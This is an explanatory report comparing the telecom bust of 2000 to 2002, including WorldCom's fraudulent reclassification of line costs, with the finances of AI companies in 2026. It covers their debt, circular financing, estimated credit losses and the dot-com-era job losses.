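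Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the reorganized Global Crossing, which valued all of its shares at about $407 million. The stock market had valued them at more than $40 billion at the peak. The old shareholders got nothing, although Sharp notes that the founder, Gary Winnick, had sold $700 million of stock before the collapse. Level 3, another network operator, bought the company in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt, and much of the network is still in use.

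Global Crossing's accounts also came under suspicion because it had swapped network capacity with other carriers in deals that made its business look stronger. Three executives each paid $100,000 in 2005 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting wrongdoing. The company's main problem, though, was debt that its sales could not support.

### WorldCom's growth by acquisition

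WorldCom began in 1983 as a small reseller of long-distance calls. Under its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, it bought more than thirty companies in the decade after its shares began trading in 1989, according to GMT Research. Ebbers paid for many of them with WorldCom shares, so his strategy depended on a rising share price, according to *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the findings of a committee of new WorldCom directors.

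A company with a high share price can use its shares to buy other companies, which can look like growth. Suppose a company has a billion shares trading at $40 and earns $1 billion, or $1 per share. It buys another company that also earns $1 billion for $20 billion, paid in 500 million new shares. The combined company earns $2 billion on 1.5 billion shares, or $1.33 each. Profit per share has risen by a third, although neither business has improved. If the buyer's shares had been worth only $10, it would have needed two billion new ones, and profit per share would have fallen to 67 cents.

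WorldCom's largest purchase was MCI, a long-distance carrier with yearly revenue of $19.7 billion, compared with WorldCom's own $7.4 billion. WorldCom paid about 1.13 billion shares and $7 billion in cash for it in 1998. In October 1999 it agreed to merge with Sprint in a deal valued at $115 billion, which would also have given it a mobile phone network. The companies abandoned the merger in July 2000 after the Justice Department objected that it would harm competition. That left Ebbers without a purchase large enough to keep up WorldCom's old growth rate.

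The business was also getting worse, as regional phone companies took long-distance customers and prices fell. Beresford and his colleagues write that carriers had signed long contracts to lease capacity for demand that never appeared. WorldCom had to pay for these lines whether or not customers used them. In November 2000 it cut its forecast of yearly revenue growth from 12 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, and its shares fell 20 percent in a day.

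Ebbers also had a personal reason to want a high share price. He had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom stock, and his lenders could demand repayment if the price fell. The board lent him more than $400 million of company money, according to *Restoring Trust* (Breeden, 2003), the report by WorldCom's court-appointed monitor. The loans let Ebbers repay his lenders without selling his shares.

### How WorldCom turned losses into profits

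WorldCom's largest expense was "line costs", the fees it paid other carriers to use their lines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Bernard J. Ebbers*, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told Ebbers in September 2000 that profits would fall short and recommended a public warning. Ebbers refused, and the two agreed to hide the shortfall.

At first Sullivan's staff reduced accruals, which are sums a company sets aside for bills it expects. A company may do this when the bills turn out smaller than expected, but WorldCom did it without good reason, cutting its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. By the end of 2000 little was left in the accruals, so Sullivan had line costs recorded as investment.

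Accountants treat an expense and an investment differently. A company subtracts this month's rent from this month's profit, because the benefit ends with the month. It spreads the cost of a machine that lasts ten years over those ten years, and each year's share is called depreciation. WorldCom's line costs were like rent, but it recorded some of them as if it had bought equipment. The invented company below does the same with $100 million of line costs, spread over ten years.

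| $ million | Honest accounts | $100 million of line costs recorded as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Line costs | 520 | 420 |
| Other costs | 500 | 500 |
| Depreciation of the moved costs | 0 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | −20 | +70 |
| Cash gained or lost | −20 | −20 |

A loss of $20 million becomes a profit of $70 million, but the company still has $20 million less cash than before. It must also repeat the trick every year, each time adding another $10 million to yearly depreciation. Free cash flow would not have improved, because it subtracts both investment and running costs.

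WorldCom reported line costs of about 42 percent of revenue quarter after quarter, when the true figure was typically above 50 percent. Beresford and his colleagues calculated that in three quarters, moving costs out of expenses was enough by itself to turn a loss into a profit.

| Quarter | Reported pre-tax profit | Line costs recorded as investment | Result without that entry |
|---|---|---|---|
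| Second quarter 2001 | $159 million | $560 million | $401 million loss |
| Fourth quarter 2001 | $401 million | $841 million | $440 million loss |
| First quarter 2002 | $240 million | $818 million | $578 million loss |

WorldCom also inflated its revenue. Its staff tracked the gap between actual sales and the growth Ebbers had promised, then looked for accounting entries to close it. Sullivan warned Ebbers in a June 2001 voicemail that the figures already contained "accounting fluff". Many finance employees knew or suspected that the entries were wrong, but most feared for their jobs.

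Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, began examining the company's capital spending in May 2002, shortly after Ebbers resigned. According to the SEC, she found questionable transfers of line costs and reported them to the chairman of the board's audit committee around 12 June. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had wrongly transferred $3.852 billion of these costs.

That figure grew as investigators went back further and looked at other accounts. By March 2003 Beresford and his colleagues had found $9.25 billion of improper entries from 1999 to early 2002. When the company, by then renamed MCI, finished correcting its accounts a year later, it had cut its pre-tax income for 2000 and 2001 by $74.4 billion (MCI, 2004). Most of that reduction, $59.8 billion, came from write-downs rather than fraud, mainly because the businesses and equipment WorldCom had bought were worth far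 less than their recorded value. Corrections to line costs came to $4.8 billion.

### Most of the fall came before the fraud was known

WorldCom's market value peaked at $175 billion in June 1999, according to GMT Research, and had fallen by more than 80 percent by March 2002, when the public learned of an SEC inquiry. The shares had peaked at $62 and closed at 83 cents just before the company disclosed the accounting trick in June 2002, according to ABC News' *WorldCom Admits $3.8 Billion Accounting Trick*. When trading resumed on 1 July, they fell to 6 cents by the end of the day, as CNN/Money's *WorldCom* (2002) reported.

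WorldCom's share price fell 93 percent after the announcement, but that drop was only about 1 percent of the peak price. The Justice Department put the resulting loss at more than $2 billion, whereas Breeden estimated that shareholders had lost about $200 billion in all. AT&T and Sprint shares also lost at least three-quarters of their value between January 2000 and 25 June 2002, so the industry's downturn probably explains most of WorldCom's fall.

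The fraud still cost shareholders money. False profits probably kept WorldCom's share price higher for longer, so people who bought in 2001 paid too much. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York wrote in *U.S. v. Ebbers* (2020) that Ebbers's crimes cost investors "hundreds of millions, perhaps billions" of dollars. Gregory Sidak (2003) argued in *The Failure of Good Intentions* that the false figures also misled competitors and regulators, in which case WorldCom caused part of the downturn it suffered from.

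WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002 with $107 billion of assets and $41 billion of debt (Beltran, 2002, *WorldCom files largest bankruptcy ever*). It was the largest US bankruptcy up to then, well ahead of Enron's. But the company later wrote off about $80 billion of those assets, which left roughly $27 billion, much less than it owed.

It is unclear whether WorldCom would have survived with honest accounts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were reviewing its credit before it announced the fraud, and its bonds lost their investment-grade rating in May 2002. But AT&T and Sprint went through the same downturn without going bankrupt. The announcement at least removed any chance that lenders would give WorldCom more time.

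WorldCom had cut nearly 17,000 jobs in the month before its bankruptcy filing, PBS (2002) reported, and Breeden put the total job losses at tens of thousands. Many employees also lost retirement savings held in WorldCom stock. Most bondholders recovered 35.7 cents on the dollar, partly in new shares, according to *MCI emerges from Chapter 11*. Creditors of the old MCI did better under a settlement that gave senior creditors 79 cents, suppliers nearly 53 cents and another group of bondholders 44.5 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WorldCom, Creditors in Accord*.

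WorldCom's customers kept their phone and internet service throughout the bankruptcy. The company emerged as MCI on 20 April 2004, still with 50,000 employees (MCI, 2004). Verizon bought it in 2006. A jury convicted Ebbers in 2005, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Sullivan had testified that Ebbers repeatedly told him to "hit the numbers" (Los Angeles Times, *CEO’s Steep Rise, Swift Fall End in 25-Year Prison Term*). Sullivan pleaded guilty and received five years (Fox News, *Federal appeals court affirms conviction of former WorldCom CEO Bernard Ebbers*).

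### OpenAI and the need for new money

OpenAI resembles the internet start-ups in that it spends far more than it earns and relies on investors to cover the difference. At the end of November 2026, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, some 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Such annual figures are projected from sales over a shorter period, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates them.

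Forlini also relays a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told her that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash it can spend, the burn-rate sum gives

$130 billion ÷ $3.75 billion a month = about 35 months

That is a much stronger position than Pets.com had. But OpenAI's money would last only about 17 months if its monthly loss doubled, and it has promised to spend much more. In spring 2026 its data center commitments were around $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026), which equals twelve years of revenue at the November pace. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought.

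A missed target is weak evidence that a company is failing. OpenAI also missed one in the first quarter, and its spokesperson called the report about it "clickbait", according to The Next Web. Revenue then rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second and almost three times the figure of a year earlier, as 杨 (2026) reported from Bloomberg's figures in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. The adjusted operating loss shrank from 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent, but that was still $10.9 billion in three months. The larger worry is that growth seems to have stopped in October and November.

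OpenAI could slow its losses by training fewer new models, but customers might then leave for competitors. Anthropic probably finds it easier to raise money for now. Xinhua reports that Anthropic's shares were below their offering price on 24 November, but Forlini reports that they were 45 percent above it on 4 December. A developer that relies on selling shares cannot count on such a price lasting.

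### CoreWeave, Oracle and borrowed money

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers and rents them out. Sharp calls it the most heavily indebted company of its kind. In the third quarter of 2025 it made an operating profit of about $52 million but had interest costs of about $311 million, six times as much. Its revenue had more than doubled in a year, so that quarter may be a poor guide to its finances in late 2026, but it shows why a fall in rental prices would be dangerous. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent on 4 December 2026, according to Forlini. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that shares in its competitors Nebius and IREN also fell.

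CoreWeave usually signs up customers before it builds, whereas Global Crossing built much of its network first and hoped that demand would follow. This is the main argument against comparing the two companies. By September 2025 CoreWeave had about $55.6 billion of contracted future revenue. But it will receive that money only if its customers can pay, and OpenAI alone accounted for up to $22.4 billion of CoreWeave's contracts. If OpenAI ran short of money, CoreWeave could fail even though it had borrowed against signed contracts.

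A bankrupt chip owner might also leave less of value behind than Global Crossing did, because chips lose their value much faster than fiber. Global Crossing's network was still valuable when Level 3 bought it nine years after the bankruptcy. A buyer of the chip owner's assets would have to restart the chips quickly and would pay mainly for the buildings and power connections.

Oracle is in a stronger position, because it also sells business software and earned about $12 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. But it owed more than $100 billion by the end of November 2025 and has promised to build data centers for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annual revenue at the November 2026 pace. On 4 December Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua. Investors evidently doubt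 that Oracle will earn enough from its data centers, but a low share price alone cannot bankrupt it while its older business still pays the interest on its debt.

### Hyperscalers and the dispute over depreciation

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from shopping, software and advertising. They are closer to Cisco, which lost about $1 billion in its 2001 fiscal year and survived easily. They could also free up a lot of cash by building less. If the big technology companies spent half of what Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027, they would have about $400 billion of that year's operating cash left. Their signed commitments would make such a deep cut difficult, but unlike OpenAI, they don't need new investors to stay in business. CoreWeave would still owe interest if it stopped growing.

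Some critics argue that the hyperscalers' profits are overstated because they spread the cost of chips over too many years. The usual calculation is

yearly depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ years of use

A $40,000 chip with no resale value costs $6,667 a year if it is written off over six years and $13,333 if it is written off over three. If the four hyperscalers put 60 percent of their $745 billion of 2026 capital spending into servers, as Alphabet does, those servers will cost them about $75 billion a year over six years or $149 billion a year over three. The gap of almost $75 billion would not by itself turn their profits into losses, since the four companies earned nearly $400 billion after tax in 2025, but it would grow with each further year of heavy purchases.

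The investor Michael Burry thinks chips have short useful lives, and in November 2025 he estimated that big AI spenders would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies can point to old chips, such as Google's, that still earn money. But they disagree about how long to depreciate their equipment. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. It is not yet clear who is right, because nobody has seen how quickly chips lose their earning power when demand is weak.

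Even if Burry is right, the hyperscalers are not doing what WorldCom did. A chip is an asset that lasts for years, whereas WorldCom's line costs paid for services it had already used. The hyperscalers publish their depreciation periods, so investors who disagree can recalculate the profits, as Burry did. WorldCom hid its entries from investors and kept its internal auditors away from the relevant accounts. Beresford and his colleagues found that WorldCom had also improperly reduced its depreciation, so depreciation can be part of a fraud. But the sign of fraud would be false or unsupported entries, not a long depreciation period that the company discloses.

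An AI firm's resemblance to WorldCom is not evidence of fraud. Fast growth, large debts and a falling share price were common among honest companies in 2000 and are common among AI firms in 2026. Nvidia reportedly faces an SEC inquiry and was expected to file its accounts late, so investors have good reason to be careful with its figures, but many inquiries end without charges. Still, some fraud among AI firms would not be surprising. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that about a tenth of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that only about a third of this fraud is detected.

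Honest mistakes could easily cost investors more than fraud. WorldCom's write-downs for 2000 and 2001 were more than six times as large as all the improper entries that Beresford and his colleagues found. A hyperscaler that overestimated the life or usefulness of its data centers would face the same kind of loss without having deceived anyone.

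## Who would bear the credit losses

When Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, their lenders lost tens of billions of dollars. Such losses can hurt businesses outside telecoms and AI, because a lender that has lost money may have less to lend. The damage depends heavily on who the lenders are, since a pension fund can absorb a loss that would force a bank to cut its lending.

### Why losses at banks do more harm

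Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans with $90 from depositors and $10 from its shareholders. The shareholders' $10 is the bank's capital, which takes the first losses. Regulators require capital to be at least a certain share of loans, say 10 percent. If borrowers fail to repay $2, the bank has $98 of loans but only $8 of capital, enough to support $80 of loans. Unless it can raise more capital, it has to shrink its lending by another $18, and the borrowers it turns away may be restaurants or home buyers. A pension fund that loses $2 on a bond is $2 poorer, but it has no depositors to repay and doesn't have to sell anything.

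The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* compares two past crashes by who bore the losses. In the dot-com crash, many investors each lost a little, which limited the damage. In the British railway bust of the 1860s, the losses fell on banks, which then cut new lending and deepened the downturn.

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor ran a more systematic test in *Leveraged Bubbles*, which they summarized in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016). They used records from 17 advanced economies going back to 1870 and counted a bubble when prices rose unusually far and then fell by at least 15 percent. They left out 2007 and later years to keep the global financial crisis from driving the results.

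| Type of recession | Output per person after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble, average credit growth | about 1% lower | about 7% higher |
| With a share-price bubble | about 2% lower | about 4% higher |
| With a house-price bubble and fast credit growth | a deeper fall | still lower |

Five years after the start of a recession that followed a share-price bubble, output per person was about 3 percent lower than at the same point after an ordinary recession. After a house-price bubble with fast credit growth, it was more than 7 percent lower. These figures compare groups of recessions, and Jordà and colleagues do not claim that the bubbles caused all of the differences.

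Credit growth made housing bubbles much worse, but it made no statistically significant difference after share-price bubbles. This makes sense because most people borrow to buy a home and few borrow to buy shares. The finding weakens the case that AI debt would greatly increase the damage from a fall in AI shares.

But the test measures bank lending across a whole economy, so it could easily miss heavy borrowing by a single industry, especially from lenders other than banks. By that broad measure, the United States is not in a credit boom. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarizes the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, which found that household debt relative to GDP was below its historical median and that business debt was high but slowly falling. AI companies, however, have been borrowing much faster than everyone else.

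### The telecom defaults of 2000 to 2002

Telecom companies around the world borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001, according to a speech Alan Greenspan gave in November 2002. Lenders had thought the debt was safe, believing that the companies could always sell more of their highly valued shares to repay it. When share prices collapsed, the companies lost this way of raising money just as they needed it.

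Many of the weaker companies had sold high-yield or "junk" bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, kept yearly statistics on the US junk-bond market.

| Year | Defaults on US high-yield bonds | Share of the market | Price soon after default, per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $30 billion | 5.1% | 26 cents |
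| 2001 | $64 billion | 9.8% | 26 cents |
| 2002 | $97 billion | 12.8% | 25 cents |

More than a quarter of the market defaulted within three years. At these prices, bondholders lost about $142 billion, or 1.3 percent of annual GDP. Those who kept their bonds sometimes did better, as most of WorldCom's bondholders did.

The losses were large but widely spread. California's pension fund for public employees lost more than $500 million on its WorldCom investments, which was less than half a percent of its assets. Mutual funds and insurers took many of the other losses. Banks had also passed on part of their risk through credit default swaps, contracts in which another investor agrees to pay if a borrower defaults. Greenspan credited these contracts with preventing severe distress in the financial system.

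Banks lost money on loans, but JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup stayed profitable. JPMorgan Chase had lent heavily to telecom and energy companies, and its profit fell to $1.7 billion in 2002. Citigroup earned $15.3 billion that year. Only 22 insured US banks failed from 2000 to 2002, all small or medium-sized. The largest, Superior Bank in Illinois, had about $2 billion of assets and failed because of risky consumer lending, not telecom loans.

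Banks survived the dot-com crash mainly because they had plenty of capital and because their largest business, lending to households, was doing well. Greenspan's explanation, that credit default swaps had spread the losses, looks weaker in hindsight. Banks used similar contracts before 2008, yet many of the mortgage losses ended up with a few large banks and the insurer AIG. Such contracts can spread losses or concentrate them, and outsiders may not find out which until borrowers default.

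Businesses found it harder to borrow after the dot-com crash. In early 2001 more than half of the large US banks in a Federal Reserve survey were tightening their standards for business loans. By October 2002 investors wanted about 11 percentage points more interest on junk bonds than on government bonds, roughly twice the gap of early 2000.

### Vendor financing at Lucent and Nortel

Telecom equipment makers were lenders too, through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customers the money to buy its products. Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment and sells it for $100 million to a young phone company, lending it the full price. The supplier reports $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit, but it has received no cash. If the customer goes bankrupt and repays only $20 million, the supplier has to write off $80 million. Half of that is cash it spent making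 the equipment, and the other half is the profit it had reported. It also loses the customer's future orders.

By late 2000 Lucent had promised its customers as much as $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, more than a quarter of its yearly sales. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion, of which roughly $1.4 billion was outstanding. Many of the borrowers were new carriers that had trouble getting money elsewhere.

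Lucent's worst loan went to Winstar, which used rooftop antennas to connect office buildings to the internet. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, and by the spring of 2001 Winstar owed about $700 million. When Lucent refused to advance another $90 million, Winstar filed for bankruptcy. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment early so that Lucent could report higher sales. It ordered Lucent to return $188 million.

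Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 fiscal year, and Nortel set aside hundreds of millions of dollars. The drop in orders, which cut Lucent's yearly sales by more than half, hurt much more than these losses. The loans probably did most of their damage earlier, by making demand look stronger than it was and encouraging suppliers to expand.

### What AI companies owe in 2026

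By October 2026 Meta's free cash flow had turned negative, as Alphabet's and Amazon's already had, according to The Next Web. A company in that position has to draw on its savings, sell shares or borrow.

Most of the hyperscalers' borrowing has been in investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The five largest hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times their average for the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026). By autumn 2026, hyperscalers were selling 10 percent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*).

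Companies also borrow for data centers in ways that keep the debt out of their own accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, explains the usual arrangement. Investors create a separate company to own a data center. It borrows most of the money from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses using money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often guarantees part of the debt. Its rent pays the lenders. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligation is very similar to a debt. Banks also give these separate companies credit lines.

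| Obligation | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded debt for AI computing | over $1.1 trillion | October 2026 |
| Debt in the accounts of seven technology companies | over $800 billion | June 2026 |
| Leases, contracts and guarantees that seven companies do not count as debt | about $3 trillion | November 2026 report |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | close to $1 trillion | November 2026 report |
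| Private loans for AI computing | no reliable total | – |

The first figure comes from 樊, the $3 trillion from Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and the other two amounts from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). All four trace back to the Federal Reserve's report. They overlap, so adding them up would be wrong. A bank loan to Alphabet could appear in two rows, and the rent Meta owes on a data center is the money that will repay the data center's lenders.

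The bank figure is also easy to misread because it includes exposure to large technology firms and utilities, most of which would survive an AI equity bust. Still, it casts doubt on The Economist's view that American banks were exposed mostly indirectly, through the private lenders they finance, though that view predates most of the borrowing of 2026.

The pace of borrowing is uncertain. Zawya (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related companies would borrow nearly $570 billion worldwide in 2026. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Part of the difference may come from different definitions, but borrowing probably also grew faster than Morgan Stanley expected.

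Some investors have borrowed to buy AI shares. Suppose an investor owns $100 of these shares and owes $50 on them, the most their broker allows. If the shares fall to $80, the investor has to sell $20 of them, a quarter of the holding, to bring the loan back to half the value of the shares. Forced sales like this push prices down further and can force other borrowers to sell. Stan reports that hedge funds' share positions and investors' loans from brokers together equal about 15 percent of the GDP of advanced economies. Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since records began in 2013, according to 樊, and a small number of funds account for most of it.

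### Circular deals

Vendor financing has returned in a more complicated form called circular financing, in which a chip maker or hyperscaler invests in or lends to an AI company that promises to buy its chips or computing power. Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as the company people most associate with the practice. Such a deal can be sensible, because a young company gets equipment it could not otherwise afford and its supplier shares in the profits if the business succeeds. But the supplier's sales then depend partly on its own money.

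The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 publicly known deals of this kind in its financial stability report of October 2026. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that investors put about $300 billion of equity into AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. According to Stan, the companies receiving the investment owe only about $320 billion of the debt. That debt and the equity give them around $620 billion toward purchases of $1.4 trillion, even if they spend it on nothing else. The other $780 billion has to come from their customers or from new investors.

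A deal that Bloomberg reported in October 2025 shows how the risks connect. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, wanted about $20 billion of computing equipment, mainly Nvidia chips. A separate company would buy the equipment with about $7.5 billion from shareholders and $12.5 billion from lenders, then rent it to xAI for five years. Nvidia would be one of the shareholders, investing up to $2 billion.

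Suppose xAI stopped paying rent after two years, when the separate company still owed $10 billion. Suppose also that the chips could be sold for only $5 billion because other AI companies were in trouble too. The lenders would lose $5 billion, and Nvidia's $2 billion stake would be worthless. Nvidia would also lose any further orders from xAI, and the used chips would compete with its new ones. Lower chip prices would reduce the value of other lenders' collateral.

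Chip makers often go further and guarantee that chips will keep a certain resale value, according to 樊. If Nvidia had guaranteed $8 billion in this example, it would have to pay the lenders $3 billion, at a time when its own sales were falling. This default is less likely now that xAI belongs to a larger company, but the same reasoning applies to weaker borrowers.

The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investments lose value just when the promised revenue fails to arrive. Promised revenue can also shrink without a default. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years, while The Decoder put them at around $600 billion in spring 2026. The two figures may not cover the same things, but a supplier that expanded to meet the larger commitment could be in trouble even if OpenAI paid every bill.

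### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate of the credit losses needs three numbers:

credit loss = AI-related debt × share that defaults × share of the defaulted debt that lenders lose

Publicly traded AI debt alone totals $1.1 trillion. Nobody knows how much private lending to add, so the middle case below assumes $500 billion and the harsh case $1 trillion. The harsh case also assumes that all AI debt, even Microsoft's, does about as badly as junk bonds did from 2000 to 2002.

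| Case | AI debt | Share defaulting | Loss on default | Credit loss | Share of US GDP | Share of bank and life insurer capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $1.1 trillion | 5% | 50% | $28 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Middle | $1.6 trillion | 15% | 60% | $144 billion | 0.4% | 5% |
| Harsh | $2.1 trillion | 30% | 75% | $473 billion | 1.5% | 16% |

US banks have roughly $2.5 trillion of capital and life insurers about $500 billion. The last column overstates the danger to both, because pension funds, bond funds and foreign investors would take many of the losses. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, warned that this could spread losses around the world. US banks earn close to $300 billion a year, so even if they bore the entire middle-case loss, about six months of profit would cover it.

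Relative to the economy, losses in the harsh case would be only slightly larger than those of junk bond investors between 2000 and 2002. They would be far smaller than the losses of the global financial crisis, which the IMF estimated in April 2009 at $2.7 trillion on American loans and securities, or about 19 percent of US GDP. Credit losses on AI debt alone are therefore unlikely to cause a banking crisis on that scale.

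The share of debt that defaults is the hardest number to choose, since no AI boom has yet ended. The loss on each default is also uncertain because it depends on what used chips would sell for in a bust, and it could be unexpectedly high if several lenders have a claim on the same chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS warned of this in June, adding that companies typically disclose little about the terms of such deals.

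Altman and three coauthors found in *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates* (2005) that lenders also tend to recover less on defaulted debt in years with many defaults, partly because so many of them are trying to sell at once. Multiplying the average default rate by the average loss on defaulted debt will therefore usually underestimate total losses. Suppose there is an even chance that 5 percent of debt defaults and lenders lose 40 percent of that amount, or that 25 percent defaults and they lose 80 percent of it. The average loss is 11 percent of all debt, but multiplying the average default rate of 15 percent by the average loss of 60 percent gives only 9 percent.

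### How dangerous the debt is

The best argument against worrying is that the largest borrowers are very profitable. The $800 billion that seven technology companies owe equals about two years of profit for the four largest hyperscalers. Those four companies and Oracle paid nearly $6 billion in interest in the second quarter of 2026, according to IMF figures reported in *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. That was more than double the figure of a year earlier, but they could still easily afford it. In 2000, companies that had never made a profit owed much of the telecom debt.

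The people who worry about AI debt mostly accept this. They are more concerned about commitments that do not appear as debt, and about weaker companies, such as CoreWeave, that depend on the hyperscalers' spending. They also point out that the situation is changing fast. In April 2026 the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* described the effect of circular financing on financial stability as modest. Six months later the IMF named an AI correction as one of the three main risks to markets.

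Hyperscalers seem very unlikely to default, even if AI shares crash, but they can protect themselves in ways that hurt weaker companies. The BIS notes that some long data center leases contain exit clauses, so a hyperscaler that wanted less space might be able to leave while the building's owner still had debts to repay. The hyperscalers' strong balance sheets therefore only partly protect lenders to those weaker companies.

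Private credit funds could also pass the damage on to ordinary businesses. Many have promised to lend to companies on request. In a crisis many companies would ask at once, and a fund short of cash might refuse new borrowers, as Vamvakidis and Wu explain. 樊 reports that in the autumn of 2026, before any wave of AI defaults, funds lending to mid-sized companies were already limiting withdrawals and investors were taking out more money than they put in.

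US banks entered the selloff with capital near record levels, but higher interest rates had left them with large unrealized losses on bonds and fixed-rate loans. The IMF tested banks around the world against a downturn that combined an AI slowdown with turmoil in bond markets, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*. Most had enough capital, but banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets fell below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent in the previous year's test. Those banks would not necessarily fail, but they would have to raise capital or lend less, which would affect their customers, including those who had never bought AI shares.

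## Jobs after the crash

US GDP fell by only 0.3 percent in the dot-com crash, but employment fell by about 2 percent and took almost four years to recover. Most of the harm to workers did not show up in the GDP figures.

### Employment from 2000 to 2005

Unemployment was about 4 percent in 2000 and peaked at 6.3 percent in June 2003, nineteen months after the recession ended. Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs between March 2001 and August 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm payroll employment has risen by 4.6 million*. They cut more than a million of those jobs after the recession ended. In *Payroll employment, 2000-2005* (2006), the bureau dates the full recovery of employment to February 2005.

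| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2001 | Recession begins and employment starts to fall |
| November 2001 | Recession ends |
| Early 2002 | GDP rises above its old peak and stays there |
| June 2003 | Unemployment peaks at 6.3% |
| August 2003 | Employment reaches its low |
| February 2005 | Employment regains its old peak |

People also stayed out of work longer than after earlier recessions. Long-term unemployment peaked eight months after the mid-1970s recession ended and seven months after the 1981–82 recession, but 22 months after the 2001 recession, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of adults with a job fell by 0.9 percentage points between the end of the 2001 recession and September 2003.

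### Where the jobs disappeared

*Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo 2010), a study by two economists at the bureau, counted jobs in eleven high-tech industries. They employed 7.5 million Americans in 2000 and lost just over a million jobs, or 14 percent, by 2004. All other industries together gained about 440,000.

| Industry | Jobs lost in Silicon Valley, 2000–04 | Fall in Silicon Valley | Fall in the rest of the US |
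|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, telecom and data processing | 31,200 | 40% | 23% |
| Computer systems design | 30,900 | 28% | 11% |
| Chips and electronic components | 30,600 | 33% | 33% |
| Computers and related equipment | 20,000 | 34% | 26% |
| Communications equipment | 8,900 | 43% | 41% |
| All eleven high-tech industries | 140,400 | 26% | 13% |
| All industries | 366,200 | 12% | 0.2% |

Computer services held up much better outside Silicon Valley, but chip makers and communications equipment makers cut jobs about as deeply everywhere. Silicon Valley's other industries lost about 226,000 jobs, or 1.6 for every high-tech job lost. Many of those workers had probably depended on technology companies and their employees as customers.

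Silicon Valley's job losses came mostly after the steep fall in share prices. In December 2000, when the Nasdaq had already fallen by half, unemployment in Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, was only 2.4 percent. A year later it was 7.0 percent. About 60 percent of Silicon Valley's high-tech job losses came in 2002, after the national recession had ended.

Average high-tech pay in Silicon Valley fell 16 percent after inflation between 2000 and 2004, to about $101,000. At computer makers it fell 44 percent. These figures include gains from stock options, so part of the drop reflects lower share prices rather than smaller salaries.

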